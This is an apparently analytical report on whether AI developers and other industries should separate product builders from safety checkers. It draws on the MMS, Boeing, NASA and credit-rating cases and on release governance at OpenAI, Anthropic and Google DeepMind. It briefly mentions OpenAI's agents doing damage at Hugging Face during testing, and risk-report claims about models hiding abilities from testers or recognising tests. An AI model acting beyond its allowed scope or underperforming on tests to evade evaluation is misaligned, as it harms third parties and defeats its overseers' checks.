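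According to the inquiry, the regulator's place inside the ministry made these problems worse but was not their only cause. A regulator that moves to another ministry can keep its old habits and its dependence on the industry's expertise. The inquiry warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not be enough.

### The Minerals Management Service

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) because dividing responsibility for offshore oil between two agencies had worked badly. Before 1982, one agency leased offshore tracts to oil companies, and another supervised the drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. The two quarrelled over their responsibilities, and a federal commission found that poor collection and unreported oil were costing the government several hundred million dollars a year. The new agency combined offshore leasing,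 revenue collection and safety.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. The well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that a consultant had warned the MMS six years earlier that the device meant to stop blowouts might fail in deep water, but the agency required no changes. Government investigators had found that some of its staff had accepted meals, trips and other gifts from oil companies.

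About a month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" had to be divided. By October 2011 the department had set up separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety.

The Interior Department has now undone half of that reform. On 10 July 2026 it merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration, but left revenue collection separate. *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order that created the new body, argues that having two bureaus duplicated leadership, computer systems and support staff. It adds that the safety rules written after the disaster remain in force, and that reviews mainly blamed the companies operating the well, not the structure of the MMS. But the order also says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities,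 so the people who police safety again work for an agency with a mission to expand production.

Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators have warned the merger could weaken oversight. In its statement *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, the environmental group NRDC cites an independent commission's finding that keeping leasing and safety together created dangerous conflicts of interest. The department's point about the companies doesn't answer this objection, because a company's mistakes can cause a blowout that a stricter regulator would have prevented.

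### Did the combined mandate cause the failures?

Carrigan tested the general claim with scores from a federal grading exercise. Between 2002 and 2008, President George W. Bush's budget office rated almost every government programme from 0 to 100 on how well it achieved its goals. Carrigan averaged the scores of 1,062 programmes within each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with more money.

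| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 9 points lower than the rest. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for agencies' funding and political leanings, and it was just as large when he compared agencies within the same department.

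The mixed agencies' regulatory programmes scored about as badly as their other programmes (49.0 and 48.2), which suggests that the agencies were not neglecting regulation. Confusion about goals seems to partly explain the low scores. In mixed agencies, 29% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. But mixed agencies still did worse than other agencies after Carrigan allowed for this. He suggests that their work may also be harder because it requires different groups to coordinate.

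The scores have serious limits. They record the judgement of budget officials, who rated agencies with conservative leanings more highly. The political difference between the labour and interior departments corresponded to about 11 points, more than the effect of a mixed mandate. Carrigan's mixed group also includes any regulator with a separate non-regulatory programme, whether or not it promotes the industry it regulates. The gap in scores does not show that splitting a mixed agency would improve it. If two tasks depend on each other, the separate agencies would still have to coordinate them.

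Carrigan then examined the MMS and concluded that its revenue work had little to do with its safety failures. The revenue and offshore staff hardly mixed. Most of the accountants worked in Colorado and most of the engineers in Louisiana, and their computer systems were not fully linked. The offshore staff sometimes failed to pass on corrected production figures, which made it harder to collect revenue.

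Critics had pointed out that the MMS could use oil companies' payments to cover part of its budget. Carrigan answers that this money came from rent on tracts that were not yet producing oil and that Congress fixed the amount in advance, so approving more drilling would not have earned the agency more money.

Leasing and safety were much closer together, and Carrigan accepts that they could conflict. But he blames politicians for how the MMS resolved the conflict. From the mid-1990s, presidents and Congress pushed for more offshore oil. A 2006 law required the agency to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year, while Congress held no hearings on offshore safety regulation. Public support for more production was also growing. Middlebury College's *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that the MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected.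 Carrigan doubts that a separate safety agency would have behaved very differently under the same pressure.

The argument about revenue is convincing. The argument about leasing is weaker, because political pressure may work better on a combined agency. A director in charge of both leasing and safety can satisfy Congress by quietly moving staff and attention from safety to leasing. If safety has its own director, someone has to overrule that director to make the same change, and the disagreement may become public. Carrigan accepts that a split could help if it shielded officials from pressure in this way.

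On this evidence, the Interior Department made an odd choice in its 2026 merger. It kept revenue separate, though Carrigan found little conflict there, and reunited leasing and safety, where a conflict was much more plausible. Leasing and safety are also the two tasks that most need to share information, so the merger may well bring the efficiency the department wants.

### The problem of choosing cases by their failures

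These agencies are famous because something went wrong. Histories rarely cover combined agencies that prevented accidents, so a list of disasters can't show how often combined agencies fail.

Carrigan's sample shows how misleading such a list can be. Of the 49 agencies in it that regulated anything, 38 had mixed mandates, meaning they also did other work. If disasters struck three of the 49 at random, all three agencies would have mixed mandates about 46% of the time. Finding mixed mandates behind several disasters is therefore weak evidence that the mandates caused them, unless one knows how common such mandates are. The AEC's case is better evidence than the list because the records of the Detroit decision show commissioners weighing delay to the programme against an unanswered safety question.

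Separate regulators fail too. The NRC did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Before Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, neither the New York Federal Reserve nor the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped the bank from hiding its debts, although only the Federal Reserve was also responsible for monetary policy. A separate regulator can also end up on the industry's side. Carrigan cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1952 account of how the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, came to help them resist competition.

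A regulator with no interest in growth may also be too strict, because people blame it for an accident but seldom for a useful plant that nobody built. In the earlier example of a release that also benefits users, a regulator who counted all the harm but ignored the benefits to users would block any release with a risk above 1%, instead of above 10%. At a risk of 5%, it would block a release with an expected net benefit of 500 (benefits of 1,000 minus expected harm of 500). Supporters of nuclear power have spent years trying to reform the NRC because they think its rules hold the industry back. Their complaint doesn't justify dismissing commissioners, but it shows that independence alone cannot settle how strict a regulator should be.

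### Which lessons apply to AI?

The closest parallel to the AEC is a government that wants its AI industry to outpace its competitors and also decides which models are safe. An AI company that judges its own product is more like Boeing, whose employees carry out some safety checks on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The company's conflict of interest is probably stronger than the AEC's was, because the company earns money from the product it judges, whereas the AEC's commissioners had no share in Detroit Edison's profits.

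Vague standards cause trouble in both fields. The AEC needed only "reasonable assurance" to approve a permit, and OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk. Both phrases leave room for optimism when the technology is new and a rival seems close behind. The AEC had some reason to allow construction before resolving every safety question, because a reactor without fuel can't melt down. But an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so a final check before public release comes too late for some risks.

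A modest remedy could follow the 1957 reforms and wouldn't require a new agency. The AEC could override the expert committee's doubts about the Detroit reactor with few consequences as long as they were secret. The reforms then made such reports public by law. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to publish its safety advisers' recommendation, including any dissent, before releasing a model. Some details would have to stay secret for security reasons, and advisers might write more cautiously if they knew the public would read their advice.

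A separate AI regulator would face the same shortage of experts that worried congressional staff in the 1950s, and AI companies can probably pay more than the government. It could also come under the kind of pressure the NRC has faced since 2025. A law can make the regulator a separate agency, but the regulator's independence also depends on whether the president can dismiss its leaders or rewrite its rules.

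The MMS's revenue and safety staff seldom needed each other, so separating them caused relatively little disruption. Its leasing and safety staff used the same environmental studies and geological data, and separating them was slow and difficult. At an AI company, safety testers have little need to work with the sales team, so separating the two would cause little disruption. But testers do need to talk to the engineers who trained the model, and separating them could cut the testers off from much of what they need to know.

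## Does it help to separate builders from checkers inside one organisation?

An organisation can employ builders and checkers in separate teams. This keeps the checkers close to the information they need, but the same managers may still control their pay and careers. Evidence from finance suggests that separate checkers judge risk more accurately, and that banks whose checkers have more power lose less in a crisis. Boeing and NASA had separate checkers before fatal accidents, but those checkers depended on the people whose work they reviewed.

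### Two teams at a credit-rating agency

The closest thing to a direct test is *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011), which compared two departments of a credit-rating agency that judged the same products under different financial incentives. The products were collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), bundles of debts that banks divided into slices and sold to investors. Losses hit the riskiest slices first, so the safest could earn the top rating, AAA. The agency's ratings team dealt with the banks and had to keep their business. Its surveillance team monitored each CDO after the rating came out and did not have to win clients. Both teams used the same model but had some freedom in choosing its inputs.

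Griffin and Tang studied 355 CDOs, issued between 2002 and 2007, for which the surveillance team reported within 180 days of the rating. On average, the surveillance team assumed a default correlation about 15% higher than the ratings team did, and a higher correlation makes very large losses more likely. It graded the underlying debts at least one notch lower in 37% of the CDOs and at least one notch higher in only 10%. As a result, its estimate of the losses that a AAA slice should be able to survive was 1.6 percentage points higher than the ratings team's average of 32.5%.

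The surveillance team's correlation figures were also a better guide to later downgrades. When its figure exceeded the ratings team's by one unit, the odds of a downgrade roughly doubled. But the average gap was only 0.116 units, which by the same estimate raises the odds by about 9%. The type of debt mattered far more. CDOs built from asset-backed securities, such as bundles of mortgages, had about 19 times the odds of a downgrade. The ratings team's optimism therefore explains only a small part of what went wrong with CDOs.

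Newer information is unlikely to explain the gap. The surveillance team worked later and may have had such information, but Griffin and Tang found a similar gap in CDOs whose pool of debts was already complete when they were rated, and in those issued before the mortgage market collapsed in 2007. Greater skill is also an unlikely explanation, since people in the industry generally thought the ratings team had better pay and more staff. Still, the data come from a single agency, which did not assign analysts to the two teams at random.

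The agency seems to have made little use of its more accurate team. By the surveillance team's figures, about 20% of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's own test for that rating. Griffin and Tang conclude that the agency apparently ignored these warnings, although they confirm only that it had not downgraded the slices before the surveillance reports appeared. If they are right, separating the teams helped the agency measure risk more accurately but did not change its decision.

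### Risk managers at banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined whether it matters how much power the checkers have. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and scored each on six facts. Four concern the chief risk officer, who is in charge of risk across the whole bank: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

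The main measure is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. That would cut the average fall on those days from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%, which is useful but modest.

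These figures may not show cause and effect. A cautious bank might both avoid risky loans and hire a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer would get credit for the bank's caution. There is some evidence of this, since the banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. But banks that plan to take more risks might instead hire stronger risk managers, and a simple comparison would then understate how much those managers help.

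Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in culture, and the link remained. But a bank that becomes more cautious may cut its exposure and promote its risk officer in the same year. They therefore predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. The result again suggested a real effect, but the method works only if those changes had no other connection with the bank's later risk. That assumption is debatable, because a 1999 law that let banks enter new lines of business may have affected banks of similar size in several ways at once. Ellul and Yerramilli say that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

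The study is better evidence about the power of checkers than about separation itself. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, but even in 2009 only 44% of those officers were among the five best-paid executives. The losses it measures also fell on the banks' own shareholders, so a powerful risk officer at an AI company might do a lot to prevent failures that cost the company money but much less to protect people outside it.

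### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies heavily on employees of the firms it regulates to carry out checks on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role. They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing appointed, paid and supervised them. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty sensor data caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

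*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the FAA handed more and more of the checking to Boeing. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, or one for every 33 of Boeing's checkers.

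That same month, Boeing surveyed its checkers, and more than 520 replied. Of these, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had perceived it more than once. About two-thirds of the checkers did not reply, so the true rates could be higher or lower, but at least 200 checkers had felt pressure. Boeing's chief executive told Congress that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report pressure, but 29% worried about the consequences of doing so.

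Boeing's checkers also had information that the FAA lacked. In a simulator, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Several checkers knew about this, but none told the FAA, and no rule required them to. In 2016 another checker asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments and did not pass the question on. Engineers who did such checks had once dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA, but a newer system put Boeing managers between them, partly to reduce the number of enquiries to the FAA's experts.

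Delegation alone does not explain the crashes. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, yet US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Many of the airlines' planes, however, predated the newer system. The FAA's own employees felt pressure too. In a later survey, 56% of respondents in its certification service said that outside pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to take the wider survey responded.

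The FAA wrote to Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on the company's checkers (Claims Journal, 2020). Congress then passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020 (Senate Commerce Committee). It gives the FAA a say in who becomes a checker and makes it illegal for supervisors to interfere with the checkers' work.

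The pressure did not end at once. Aviación al Día's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021) reports that 11 of 32 checkers interviewed by the FAA raised concerns. Earlier that year, Boeing had agreed to pay $6.6 million over violations that included undue pressure. According to The Air Current, an expert panel later credited Boeing with reorganising the checkers' management, which left fewer opportunities for interference. But Boeing employees told the panel they doubted the company's wider safety programme would last.

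In September 2025 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue some of the certificates that clear individual 737 MAX and 787 planes to fly, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA could compare the results to see whether Boeing's inspectors find fewer faults than its own.

### NASA and the Columbia accident

In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and struck its wing. Engineers asked for images of the shuttle in orbit to check for damage, but managers turned them down. Columbia broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

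The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and had said little while others discussed the foam. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission had recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety work across the agency. NASA created an office at its headquarters, but the Columbia board found that the office lacked direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

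The board called for an independent technical authority, a body of engineers who would set the technical requirements and decide on every waiver (official permission to skip a required safeguard). Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A programme manager who wanted a waiver would therefore need the agreement of someone who gained nothing from an earlier launch. NASA set up such an authority and later spread it among engineering, safety and medical staff at its centres. Programmes do not fund these officials, who can take a disagreement up to the head of the agency.

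The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but that record is too short to show whether the change worked. Two of the first 113 flights had been lost, and even at that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68%.

### The three lines model

Many large companies, especially in finance, organise their checking according to the three lines model. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains how it divides responsibility for risk. A company preparing to release an AI model with strong hacking skills might apply it like this:

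1. The first line builds the product and owns the risk. The team that develops the model is responsible for making it safe, even if other people check its work.
2. The second line provides expertise and challenges the builders. A risk team might help design the hacking tests and question an optimistic reading of the results.
3. The third line is internal audit, which reviews the work of both teams for the board. It might discover that the risk team skipped a test that the company's safety framework requires.

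A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how much to trust that assessment. Boards need this second opinion because their outside members work part-time and get most of their information from executives, who may leave out bad news.

Schuett argues that AI companies especially need internal audit because their methods for assessing risk are immature. The people who develop a model often also test it during training, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. Auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and question the conclusions. They could also check whether the company follows its safety framework. If the framework calls for a pause when safeguards are inadequate, everyone involved has a strong incentive to find them adequate. Employees might also be able to report concerns safely to auditors, without sending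 sensitive information outside the company. When Schuett was writing, no leading AI developer appeared to have an internal audit unit.

Schuett accepts that internal auditors would slow releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. Executives also tend to find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett still thinks the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Studies in other industries link internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger controls, but nobody has measured its effects at an AI company.

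Reporting to the board helps only if the board responds. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to the company's directors in February and March 2019 about exhausted workers and pressure to meet production schedules. Pierson told the House committee's staff that no director replied. The staff found no evidence that these production problems contributed to the crashes, but the directors could not have known that when the letters arrived.

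### Setting up internal audit at an AI company

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three things auditors could examine. These are the model itself, for example by checking whether tests of dangerous abilities are valid; the systems around it, such as the controls that stop thieves from copying it; and how the company makes decisions, including who can block a release. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of the model as the most expensive and disruptive, and expect the findings from these audits to go out of date fastest because new ways of attacking models keep appearing. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest, and their findings last longest.

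A company might sensibly audit its decision-making first, since a review of who can block a release should still be useful several models later. But the auditors could confirm that the right people signed off on a test without noticing that the test was badly designed.

The company must also decide who will do the audits. In-house auditors make it easier to protect secrets, but an outside firm is more independent. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. Developers release major models about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases in a row, but more frequent audits would take up more of the safety team's time. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different areas at different intervals.

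The European Union's code of practice gives companies a reason to settle these questions. Developers that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing whether their management of the most serious risks is adequate, and must report the results to the board or a similar body. The code does not require an internal audit unit to do the assessment.

### Copying the independence of government agencies

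*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes giving safety teams some of the protections that US law gives independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The company could not freely dismiss the team's members, and the board would have to approve their appointment. A separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. Caputo's main example is OpenAI, where the chief executive chose the Safety Advisory Group and the board relied on that group for the information it would need to overrule the chief executive.

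Protecting checkers from dismissal addresses the fear that Boeing's survey revealed. It would also protect checkers who were bad at their jobs, so the company would need a way to remove them for good cause, with someone other than the chief executive judging the case. It would do little about the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found in agents whose fee was fixed, because a checker with complete job security may still want colleagues to succeed.

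Board approval gives little protection if the board itself is weak. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of them lost their seats. A fixed term does not guarantee protection either, since a president recently dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partway through one. A company's internal rules are easier to change than a federal law, so Caputo's protections would be stronger if the company could not remove them without an outsider's consent.

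The separate fund resembles the Columbia board's demand that headquarters pay for the technical authority. Managers would find it harder to punish an unwelcome finding with a budget cut. But the cost of testing tends to rise as models become more capable, so a fund that was generous one year could be too small two years later. Caputo concedes that all this would create friction and use resources that could go towards useful products, and says that companies would still need outside regulation.

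### Friction and lost information

A company has less reason than the public to accept friction from internal checks. In the earlier example, a release with a 5% chance of causing 10,000 of harm carried an expected harm of 50 to the developer and 450 to everyone else. A strong internal review that halved that chance would save the developer 25 and everyone else 225. If the delay would lose the developer 40 in sales to a rival, the developer does better to skip the review. The public would usually want the review, unless the rival's product were just as dangerous. Companies are therefore likely to set up weaker checks than the public would choose, even when their managers understand the benefits.

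The loss of information is harder to judge. Aghion and Tirole's theory of authority suggests that builders might say less to a checker whom nobody can pressure. At Boeing, though, the checkers already knew about the pilot's slow response to MCAS, and the information did not get from them to the FAA. This suggests that checkers can work next to builders if they report to someone else and have a duty to pass on what they learn.

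The rating agency's surveillance analysts got their data from the trustees who administered the CDOs, so they did not have to rely on what the ratings team chose to tell them. An AI company could also limit the loss by letting its checkers read training and testing records directly. The checkers would then depend less on the builders' goodwill, although the records would not include tests nobody ran or doubts nobody wrote down.

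## Who decides at an AI company whether a model is safe to release?

At all the leading AI companies, executives decide whether to release a model. The companies differ mainly in who can overrule those executives. At OpenAI, a committee of the foundation that controls the company can halt a release. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors but can't itself block a release. Google DeepMind answers only to Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

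### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or strengthening its protections. Chief executive Sam Altman or his delegate can reject the advice. The company's leaders appoint and pay the group's members and can dismiss them, so the group's influence depends on whether the leaders listen.

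OpenAI has two safety frameworks, and the stricter one, the Preparedness Framework, is harder to enforce. The company applied it to Astra, but it can face penalties in California for breaking the other, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with the law. According to a comparison by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level, or makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging the safeguards. It also commits the company to working with outside testers, whereas under the Frontier Governance Framework OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

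OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The company may well follow those practices, but it could drop them with less legal risk than it would face for dropping legally required ones.

The Preparedness Framework also left the safeguards for critical models to a later update, which OpenAI intended to make before any model reached that level. When the company classed Astra as critical, it had not updated the framework since April 2025. The Safety Advisory Group therefore had to judge Astra's protections without a detailed standard written in advance.

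### The committee that can halt a release

The strongest formal check on Altman's decision is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The foundation kept a 26% stake and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions.

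OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general lets the committee require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The concessions also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. In the model of release decisions, that amounts to counting all of the harm instead of only the company's share, though it would not remove unconscious bias.

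The committee's power rests on an agreement with a state government, so OpenAI can't cancel that power by rewriting a company policy. This makes the power more secure than the internal protections for safety teams that Caputo proposed. The agreement could still change, and a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it because the structure interfered with selling shares to the public.

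The committee has used its authority. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but points out that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the delays happened. OpenAI also has not published its definition of a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell how far the committee's authority extends.

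The committee is less separate from the company than its place in the foundation suggests, because most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. At the restructuring, the people on both boards included Altman, the chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. David Vélez and Robin Vince have since joined both, and each runs a company that OpenAI features on its website as a customer. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but this power is a weak check because most of them are also foundation directors.

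Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. The agreements required OpenAI to find at least one more director in that position within a year. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board, and he attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, according to Stokel-Walker. His appointment appears to meet the requirement about a month before the deadline.

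The foundation also has financial ties to the company. Its stake is worth close to $200 billion, so a long delay that hurt OpenAI's value would also shrink the foundation's endowment. The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, so the company pays for its own overseer. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on this oversight. The committee's members are part-time directors who probably depend on OpenAI's employees to tell them when something has gone wrong.

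### Anthropic's policy and its risk reports

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and 11 others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The first version, published in 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3, released in February 2026, drew criticism for replacing that promise with a looser one that takes competitors' behaviour into account.

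Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. Those plans centre on a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, in which the company argues for its own estimate of how dangerous its models are.

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions of the policy, the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the final decision on a model and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are co-founders. A co-founder can probably stand up to the chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee, but co-founders also have a very large financial stake in the products they are checking.

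The argument about misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers, and that the behaviour problems Anthropic already knows about would do little expected harm. The report also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Setting out the claims separately makes the judgement easier to criticise, because a reader can reject one and see how that affects the conclusion.

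Several kinds of reviewer examine these reports. Anthropic asked an internal team that stress-tests its safety work to review the argument in a 2025 pilot report, and METR reviewed it from outside. The August 2026 report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may find gaps in the reasoning, but it is hardly an independent reviewer of a report on whether Claude is dangerous.

Anthropic gave the trust a role in this process in April 2026. The trust can now request an outside review of a risk report, and any reviewers Anthropic selects need the trust's approval, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy. The company must also brief the trust regularly. The approval requirement means Anthropic can't choose a friendly reviewer without the trust's agreement.

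Anthropic also controls part of what an outside reviewer can publish. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company could remove any non-public information from the review. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material.

The reviews come too late to affect most release decisions. METR published this one on 5 November, 16 weeks after it assessed the models' risk in July. That is about the usual gap between major models, so the next model could already be in use when a review is published. The review might still influence later decisions, and a company that expects outside scrutiny may write a more careful report.

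Anthropic publishes the risk reports itself, with sensitive passages removed. The trust writes the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual account of the company's progress towards its mission. This lets the trust comment publicly, though in a document that the company produces.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, sets out who controls the company. The trust and the co-founders each hold a special share that gives them power over the company but no right to its profits.

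The trust's share lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of the seven directors. The founders' share, held by a company formed by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic can't dilute this majority by issuing more stock. According to the prospectus, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

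Anthropic's founders control far more of the company than they own. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each has about 240 million ordinary shares. Since another block of 846.8 million shares amounts to about 5% of the company, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth. If most of them can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The special share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

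The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic's success, which is an advantage over directors who own stock. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although the founders helped choose the first trustees. In October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. The others were the economist Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it. They would need good advice to challenge the company on a technical question.

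The trust also has no direct way to stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trust authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they could warn the board and then replace the directors they had elected with people willing to overrule Amodei, but that could take longer than the release itself. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus that release decisions go to the board.

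The trust also has to fill its seats to hold a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, reports that in early October one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties, so his side would have won if the two groups had disagreed.

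The trust's powers are not permanent. Before the share listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, according to Fortune. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders have a class of stock that votes only on certain matters. On this reading, the founders can't overrule the trust alone, but the only other support they need is from Anthropic employees.

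On 30 November, Amodei wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The pause is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but not that anyone could have made them do so.

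OpenAI's committee can halt a release directly, but it belongs to a foundation whose wealth depends on the company and most of whose directors also run it. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business but have less power over any particular model. When a decision has to be made within days, the committee's power is probably more useful than the trustees' independence, provided that the committee's members learn about the danger in time.

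### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has no foundation or trust above it. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as hacking and the automation of AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. One of Google's internal governance bodies must accept the safety case before the model's general release. The February 2025 version named the laboratory's AGI Safety Council as an example of such a body.

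Google appoints and pays the people who prepare and judge the safety case, and it can dismiss them. It also publishes the results in model cards and separate safety reports. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half of its shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Anthropic's founders have a similar majority, but they share control of the board with a trust, while Page and Brin do not. Because Google earns most of its money from advertising, the delay of a single model threatens it less than it would a smaller rival.

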